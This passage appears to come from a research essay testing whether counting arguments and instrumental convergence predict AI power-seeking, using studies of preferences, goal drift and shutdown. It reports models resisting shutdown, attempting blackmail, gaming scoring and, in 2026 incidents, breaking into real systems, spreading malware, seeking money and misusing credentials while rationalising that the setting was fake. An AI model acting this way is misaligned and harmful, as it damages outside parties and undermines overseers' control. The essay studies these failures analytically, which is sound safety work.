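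Rosenberg's reply helps with the frog, but it leaves open a question about behaviour. If an experimenter dangles a black pellet, the frog will either snap at it or not, whatever we think about its goals. Similarly, we can ask whether a robot trained on gold coins will pick up a gold ring, without having to decide whether it "really" wants coins or round gold objects. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that nobody knows which patterns in the training data will have the most influence in unfamiliar situations.

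Those situations can be common. One commenter pointed out that so many people now choose to have few or no children that South Korea's fertility rate has fallen to 0.78. Evolution shaped human desires in conditions where they led to enough children, but the same desires no longer do.

A reductionist can still describe a schemer as a system that behaves well while people can correct it and seizes power once they can't. Reductionism rules out a separate component that could hold any goal, which a simple count of goals relies on, but it leaves open whether training would produce a schemer.

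### Can the goal change while the skill stays the same?

The weak form of the orthogonality thesis can still be stated in reductionist terms, as the claim that for more or less any outcome, there could be a system that skilfully brings it about in a wide range of circumstances. This doesn't require the system to have a separate slot for its goal. Millidge's argument is about the resources one machine needs to serve many goals, whereas the thesis allows a different machine for each goal.

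But if an agent's skills and values are mixed together, we can't always change its goal without changing its abilities. Carlsmith imagines two equally intelligent and fit people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal welfare. Fred doesn't care about animals or money but loves doing the work efficiently. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion will distract him and make him gentler with the animals. Carlsmith adds, though, that people often perform well for instrumental reasons, as spies do in governments they despise.

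The example suggests that schemers are at a disadvantage. They are like Bob, who works for pay, and a model that cares about the training tasks themselves might score higher. But the example fits the strong form of orthogonality quite well, because Fred, who wants the work for its own sake, does better than Bob. If Fred's love of the work made him worse at it, that would count against the strong form.

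Goals are also harder to count when skills and values are mixed. According to *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a count of goals projects complicated minds onto a simpler space, which can distort proportions as a flat map of the globe does. On a Mercator map, Greenland looks almost as large as Africa, which is really about 14 times larger. If training changes many connected habits at once, friendly goals could take up a tiny part of the space of goals but a large part of the space of minds that training can reach, or the reverse.

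### From habits to plans for power

Instrumental convergence is more vulnerable to the reductionist critique. Carlsmith writes that it requires goals of a kind that "licenses talk about strategic instrumental reasoning". He isn't sure such talk is appropriate for neural networks, and considers confusion about it one of the most likely ways that thinking about AI alignment might be badly mistaken.

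Grace describes a machine built from a huge number of rules such as "if you are in the hallway, move north". With the right rules, it could reliably tidy a house. But it wouldn't look for strange new ways to keep the house tidy, such as locking the family out, and it wouldn't tend to become more consistent in pursuing tidiness. It would resist being switched off only if one of its rules happened to have that effect. Tarsney's first two propositions, which survive the indifference objection, don't apply to this machine because it doesn't choose whatever has the highest expected utility.

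Long tasks make such a machine harder to build. Suppose a task has 20 stages, and one of two things can happen at each. A table that gives the right response to every possible sequence of events needs about a million entries (2^20), while a description of the desired outcome stays the same length however many stages there are. The pseudonymous writer dxu, in *dxu's shortform*, suggests that a system comes to represent a goal when the outcome is easier to specify than the path to it, and that this happens largely as tasks get longer. Networks learn to add because a rule is shorter than a table of sums, and a similar bias towards shorter solutions might also favour planning over a table of responses. So the fact that networks generalise, which Belrose and Pope use against the counting argument, may be some reason to expect goal-directed systems.

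But there are options between a table and a perfect planner. *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an online discussion, describes a range from repeating a memorised plan to working out every action from the desired result. A system in between can memorise more general patterns and may then behave like a planner within one domain. Such an AI might find clever ways to win a contract without ever considering whether to disable its off switch.

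Several critics thought Belrose and Pope took reductionism too far. One later reviewer of their essay valued its parody but called its treatment of goals "terrible greedy reductionism". Carlsmith replied that he buys a flight to New York because he wants to go there, and that his idea of this goal helps explain the purchase. Another commenter described a chess program that has never promoted a pawn to a knight, which is rarely a good move. The program's past habits give no reason to expect that it ever will, but if we assume it is trying to win, we can predict that it will do so when the move is good.

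This last reply doesn't need goal realism. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Belrose and Pope name as a reductionist, proposed the "intentional stance", treating a system as though it had beliefs and desires. As *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) explains, we can use such terms exactly when they describe the system usefully. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) finds good reasons to regard many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires, but acknowledges that this is debated. Belrose has said that the essay wasn't meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals. If saying that a chess program wants to win lets us predict its moves in new positions, saying that an AI wants to finish a job might let us predict that it will avoid being switched off, whatever goals ultimately are. We therefore need to know how far such predictions hold for real systems.

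### Do language models have stable preferences?

According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), researchers still dispute which drives language models have, if any. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether each model's choices fit a single ranking. They found that larger models were more consistent. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports that the larger models in that study were also more opposed to having their values changed, which resembles an item on Bostrom's list.

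Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested models on variations of those outcomes. For example, a model that prefers a drug that eases a disease to a new library should also prefer a drug that cures the disease. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared each version with 30 fixed alternatives. In 54 percent of the comparisons, the mid-sized of three GPT-5.4 models from OpenAI never became less likely to choose an outcome as the outcome improved. The figure was 41 percent for the largest model and 25 percent for the smallest. When the models could reason before answering, the figures rose to 74, 59 and 58 percent, respectively. The test is strict, since one stray answer out of 140 can make a model fail a comparison. But the results don't support the idea that preferences simply become more coherent as models grow.

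Other tests bear more directly on instrumental convergence. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson and Shiller (2025) presented eight models with trade-offs involving shutdown, deletion, oversight and losses of computing power or capabilities. The models showed meaningfully coherent preferences in only five of the 48 pairings of model and trade-off type, and no detectable trade-off in 26. An agent that valued survival as a means to its goals should have chosen more systematically, at least if it took the scenarios seriously.

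In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran the clearest test of whether stated preferences act as goals. They asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. A single ranking for each model and topic predicted 94 percent of the choices not used to build it. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work was judged the best. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

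Work done for an outcome the model ranked highly beat work done for one it ranked low 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better, because a direct appeal to try hard produced work that won 76.8 percent of the time. The sponsor also had some effect, since work for a harmful cause won only 40.5 percent of the time against work with no sponsor. The tasks were short, and the models may not have treated the prizes as real. Still, the result is what a reductionist would expect, since a habit of choosing one outcome over another in a questionnaire need not affect anything else the model does.

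The habits do show some consistency, however. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compares five models in five deployment contexts. Broad rankings of 50 outcomes stayed mostly stable, but the rates at which models would trade one outcome for another shifted by large factors between contexts. So a model can have recognisable priorities without the fixed utility function that the theorems about power assume.

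Researchers have also studied whether agents keep a goal they are given. The *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift found that every agent it tested tended to drift further from its instructions in long tasks that combined changing demands with pressure from competing goals. More recent agents do better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), they stuck to their goal of maximising profits for an imaginary hedge fund, even under pressure. But they often drifted when they took over from weaker agents that had already drifted. These results concern how well agents follow instructions, not what they want for its own sake. Steadier agents would be more useful, but *Inherited Goal Drift* notes that the difficulty of sticking to a goal currently limits the risk from deception.

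Developers have reasons to remove that difficulty. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that long tasks reward a stable response to setbacks, and that developers increasingly train models to be consistent, although models' personas still drift in long sessions. Millidge's point that some goals are harder to instil than others is also less reassuring for systems trained this way. As one commenter on the essay observed, if training makes some goals easy to instil and others hard, an AI trained to chat should be easy to align with banter and hard to align with power-seeking. The reverse should be true of an AI trained to win long strategic games.

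## What neural network training shows about goals and power-seeking

The overfitting parody starts from the many functions that fit a set of training examples and reaches the absurd conclusion that networks will fail on new ones. Bostrom's two theses don't mention training, so the parody doesn't match any step in them. Networks' ability to add numbers they weren't trained on has no bearing on whether a paperclip maximiser is possible, or on whether more computers would help one. The parody becomes relevant when somebody adds a premise about training, such as that so many goals fit the training data that the goal an AI learns is close to arbitrary.

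### "Many ways to perform well in training"

Yudkowsky and Soares add a premise of this kind in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in its online supplements. In one supplement, they ask why an AI would pursue anything except what its developers trained it to pursue, and answer that "there are many ways to perform well in training". Their example is an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to prefer smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, but would most likely have a mixture of many such preferences. Any of these could produce a red barn in training, but they might lead to very different behaviour in a much more intelligent AI.

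If the argument relies on the number of possible motives, it has the same form as the argument that neural networks should overfit because most functions that fit the training data generalise badly. Networks do generalise, and that counts against arguments of this form.

Some passages do rely on counting. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that "most possible goals" related to playing a friendly role would turn out badly if an AI pursued them hard. Like Carlsmith's "more", this "most" needs a measure. In another supplement, they grant that training on human writing makes an AI likelier to care about human concepts, but they don't think it helps much. They compare it to asking monkeys at typewriters for one act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare, which improves the monkeys' chances enormously but still leaves them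 hopeless. But the monkeys are hopeless because they hit keys at random, whereas language models learned from human writing and can produce long stretches of *Hamlet*.

Another part of the case doesn't involve counting. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the ancestors of squirrels had to survive the winter before they had brains that could plan for it. Evolution therefore gave them an urge to hide nuts rather than a wish for descendants. They argue that gradient descent also tends to reinforce whatever most easily improves the score. They add that the training data for chatbots don't clearly distinguish helping users from getting users to say they have been helped. They take chatbots' flattery as a sign that models have learned to get users to say it.

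Training on human feedback gives us reason to expect a particular unwanted goal, which is to win the approval of the people giving the feedback. Whenever they make a mistake, a model with this goal can score higher than one that aims to help them, so training favours the approval-seeking model. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes an early case. A simulated claw trained with human feedback to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only seemed to grasp the ball. Thorstad gives the example of an agent, rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view, that put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

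Predicting failures like these does not require a measure over goals, but the failures support a weaker conclusion than the book draws. The book describes AI preferences as "practically impossible to predict". That description does not fit an AI that wants approval, because approval is close to what developers actually reward.

### Moving the coin

An agent can fail in a new situation because it becomes incompetent, or because it competently pursues something other than what its developers intended. Researchers call the second kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. The parody's overfitted networks fail through incompetence, and good performance on new test examples doesn't rule out goal misgeneralisation.

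Langosco and colleagues produced several examples in 2022. In one, an agent got a reward for opening chests, each of which required a key. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so it always made sense to pick up every key. When the experimenters made keys plentiful, the agent kept collecting them long after it had enough for the chests. In another, the CoinRun agent kept running to the right-hand end of the level when the experimenters moved the coin.

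In CoinRun, at least two goals fitted the training and the agent learned the wrong one, which at first seems to support Yudkowsky and Soares. But placing the coin at random in only a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. The reviewer who complained of "greedy reductionism" in Belrose and Pope's essay noted that this fix needn't have worked. Astronomically many strange policies would also have fitted the randomised episodes and then behaved differently in new levels.

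Suppose an agent running to the end of the level hits a randomly placed coin by accident one time in ten. Each randomised episode in which the agent gets the coin favours "get the coin" over "run right" by 10 to 1, and 20 such episodes favour it by 10^20 to 1. So a small amount of the right data can separate these two goals. But no amount of this data can rule out "get the coin, except in levels with some pattern that never came up in training", because that goal fits every episode equally well. If the agent learned the plain goal rather than one of these, the inductive bias of the training method must be the reason. Inductive bias could also explain the agent's original mistake of learning "run right", since that is about as simple as a policy can be.

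This is small-scale evidence against the premise that training picks almost arbitrarily among the goals that fit. A defender of counting arguments replied to the reviewer that we should weight solutions by our best guess at a network's inductive bias, and that even then the likely solutions that generalise in unwanted ways vastly outnumber those that generalise as we want. The reviewer asked why the same reasoning wouldn't rule out image classifiers and speech synthesis. Chatbots also follow instructions in other languages even when the examples that taught them to do so were in English.

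The defender's version avoids the mistake of counting functions, but it depends on a fact about inductive bias that nobody has measured. The reviewer's successes are evidence about that bias, though they come from tasks where people can check the results. If a classifier confuses wolves with huskies, its developers can see the error and add pictures to the training data. In CoinRun, the experimenters knew which two goals they had to separate and could do it by moving a coin. But developers can't safely give an AI a real chance to take over the world and then correct it if it does.

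Byrnes gives a different reply, arguing that a schemer can do well in training with almost any goal, so moving the coin would not distinguish such an AI's goal from the one its developers want. In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Byrnes grants that this sort of scheming is far beyond the CoinRun agent, and is unsure whether it is a good way to think about the best current language models either. The reviewer found Byrnes's comment persuasive enough to lower their rating of the essay from +9 to +1.

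The overfitting objection works well against the claim that an AI will get the wrong goal merely because many goals fit the data. It doesn't work against the claim that an AI would scheme if it already had a long-term goal and reasoned about its training. But anyone who predicts such an AI has to explain why training would give it that goal before it could scheme to protect it, and the number of possible goals doesn't explain this.

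### Learning what people value

Thorstad doubts that a highly capable AI would pursue a badly specified goal to a disastrous conclusion, because language models already understand a good deal about morality. In a story by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence with this instruction and asked if it would do the same. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad also argues that trained systems will misgeneralise to some degree, but that the range of likely errors narrows as systems become more capable and meet a wider variety of situations in training. He adds that no known example of misgeneralisation comes close to what a forecast of human disempowerment requires.

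GPT-4o's answer shows that it can identify what is wrong with the plan, but that evidently does not ensure good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that chatbots have encouraged delusions in vulnerable users, although the same chatbots will explain, if asked, that doing so is harmful. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, in which models worked no harder for the outcomes they said they preferred, is another reason not to treat answers as evidence of motives. Thorstad's point about broad training is stronger because it is about what systems do. It also fits CoinRun, where a little more variety in training was enough to correct the agent's behaviour.

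In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize the book more generally. They complain that its main chapter on misaligned goals contains almost no evidence from real AI systems and relies on an analogy with evolution. In this analogy, evolution "trained" humans to reproduce, yet few people rush to donate to sperm banks, although a donor might have hundreds of children. They reply that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network directly. They think the way a brain learns is a better comparison. For example, someone who grows up in a culture where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too, so in this case "you do get what you train for".

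The difference between genomes and weights is a good reason not to draw confident conclusions from human evolution, but it doesn't show that developers will get the goal they intend. Gradient descent directly adjusted every weight of the CoinRun agent, and the agent still learned to run to the right rather than seek the coin.

Barnett and colleagues also compare the book's claim about "most possible goals" to suspecting a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. Perhaps most conceivable goals that involve handing out cookies are sinister, but nobody suspects poison without specific evidence. The comparison is a good reply to the counting argument but a weaker reason to trust AI, since we know a great deal about colleagues and very little about machines more intelligent than we are.

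Yudkowsky and Soares list cases from 2025 that they think point to "alien" drives, including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks, extreme flattery and a chatbot that praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues answer that people do all of these things, so the list fits human drives better. Their answer is more convincing, but it doesn't make the list reassuring. A reader of their essay replied that one human with superintelligence would also be dangerous, because that person would have selfish preferences that others don't share. Training on human writing is a reason to expect human faults as well as virtues, and the argument for catastrophe requires an AI's goals to be bad but doesn't require them to be alien.

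### Instrumental behaviour over the course of training

If certain means are useful for almost any goal, we might expect a model to use them more as developers train it to get results. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model whose developers released copies from many stages of training. In the last stage, the developers rewarded the model for answers that a program could check, as in mathematics and coding.

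Alparslan and colleagues gave 16 of these copies the same 76 scenarios, which covered evading shutdown, breaking into computers, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that some influential sceptics plan to attend, and must say whether it would consider "indirect or subtle approaches" to prevent disruption. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a score of at least 0.5 as instrumental behaviour. Gemini 2.0 Flash also judged the answers.

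| Stage of training | Instrumental answers | Agreement between the two judges |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| After training on preferred answers | 38.2% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 88.2% |

The number of scenarios with an instrumental answer rose from 19 to 35 and then fell to nine. Between the first and last rows, 13 scenarios went from an instrumental answer to a harmless one and three went the other way. In a larger model from the same family, the rate of instrumental answers fell from 35.5 percent before reinforcement learning to 22.4 percent after it, but Alparslan and colleagues didn't test the stages in between.

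The exact rates are unreliable, especially at the peak, where the two judges agreed on little more than half of the answers. The experimenters also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words), and reinforcement learning often makes models' reasoning longer, so some later copies may have run out of space before proposing anything. The fall by the end is better supported than the height of the peak, because it appears in both models.

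Each scenario supplies the model's goal, so this experiment can't show whether training produced an arbitrary final goal. It measures only whether a model proposes, in words, to seek power as a means to an assigned task. Bostrom's claim that power is useful for many goals could be true however often models proposed this. The finding does count against a simple forecast that training a model to achieve any kind of outcome will make it seek power more. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may narrow a model's behaviour, since getting a mathematics problem right gives it little incentive to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. Training on long real-world tasks might have the opposite effect.

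### Tests of shutdown

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models working through a series of questions learned that requesting the next one would run a script to shut them down. The experimenters counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. Some leading systems did so in some conditions, but the paper argues that most of the results for twelve of the models might well be evidence against widespread resistance.

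Where a model did resist shutdown, instrumental convergence could explain the behaviour without any hidden goal. A model can't finish answering a set of questions once it is off, and Bostrom gave the same reason why a machine calculating digits of pi would resist shutdown. But the model might instead have a habit of removing whatever blocks its work, or might put its first instruction above a later one. One way to distinguish these explanations would be to test whether the model still resists when it has no questions left, since the need to finish them couldn't explain resistance then.

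*Revisiting the shutdown problem* also separates three claims: some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, some future systems will do so unless developers intervene, and some future systems will do so even when this leads to an existential catastrophe. The experiment is evidence for the first claim. Supporting the third requires a further argument about what those systems would be willing to sacrifice, as Thorstad's distinction between pursuing power and pursuing it catastrophically suggests.

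According to Yudkowsky and Soares, nine of ten models in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed were willing to let a person die, or acted as though they were, rather than undergo an update. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried blackmail to avoid being shut down when it had no ethical way to protect itself and the prompt told it to consider the long-term consequences for its goals. Such behaviour was rare in the released version. These tests show that models can follow the reasoning in Bostrom's thesis and act on it when a scenario prompts them to, but not that they already had a final goal of their own, since the scenarios supply both the threat and much of the reason to resist it.

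### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, models behaved similarly outside a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find a piece of secret information on a target machine in a fictional setting. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The incidents involved seven runs of about 10 to 34 hours each.

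In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. It also looked for money to pay for things it needed, and used other people's login details. This is a very clear case of instrumental convergence, because the model's assigned goal was trivial and had nothing to do with money or other people's computers, but it sought both as means to that goal. Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. Anthropic was judging its own models, but it has arranged for an independent investigation by the evaluation organisation METR. On this evidence, the incidents show power-seeking as a means to an assigned task, and they don't support the idea that training produces arbitrary final goals.

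The usefulness of power was also not enough to determine what the models did. An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, although it usually carried on when researchers reran the episode. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as part of the exercise. It became much less likely to continue when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 kept going when researchers added evidence that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. All three models had the same sort of reason to seek access, but they differed in how readily they gave it up to avoid harm.

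Anthropic describes two faults in the models. One is recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. The other is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but separate copies that saw the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. These failures are more serious than the ones involving keys and chests in Thorstad's examples, but far less serious than the disempowerment of humanity.

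To compare models, Anthropic built a simulated task that could not be solved within the permitted limits. In tests of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent, the newer Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent, Claude Opus 5 in 31 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12 percent. These rates may overstate what would happen in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and whenever a model did something severely harmful, it had expressed the correct belief that some or all of the situation was fake. But every model had the same task, so the nearly sevenfold difference between Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 has to come from the models and can't be explained by a theory of which means are useful for the task.

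Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning. One possibility is that models learn to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because many training tasks do take place in one. If so, as in CoinRun, they learned to rely on something that was true throughout training but false afterwards. The behavior that training rewards also seems to matter. When Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored, that version carried out a different simulated attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of eight ordinary models did.

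The correction Anthropic tried also resembles moving the coin. On an ordinary task, a model that finishes within the limits can get the same reward as one that would do anything to finish. Anthropic therefore made existing tasks impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It had left early versions of these tasks out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. A copy of the model from partway through training averaged about 5.2 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Training it further on a broad set of such tasks lowered the average to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

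Training on a broad set of suitable tasks moved the model in the direction its developers wanted, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training leaves goals nearly arbitrary. But the CoinRun experimenters knew in advance which two goals they had to separate. Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It learned that it needed such a test only after its models had broken into real systems.
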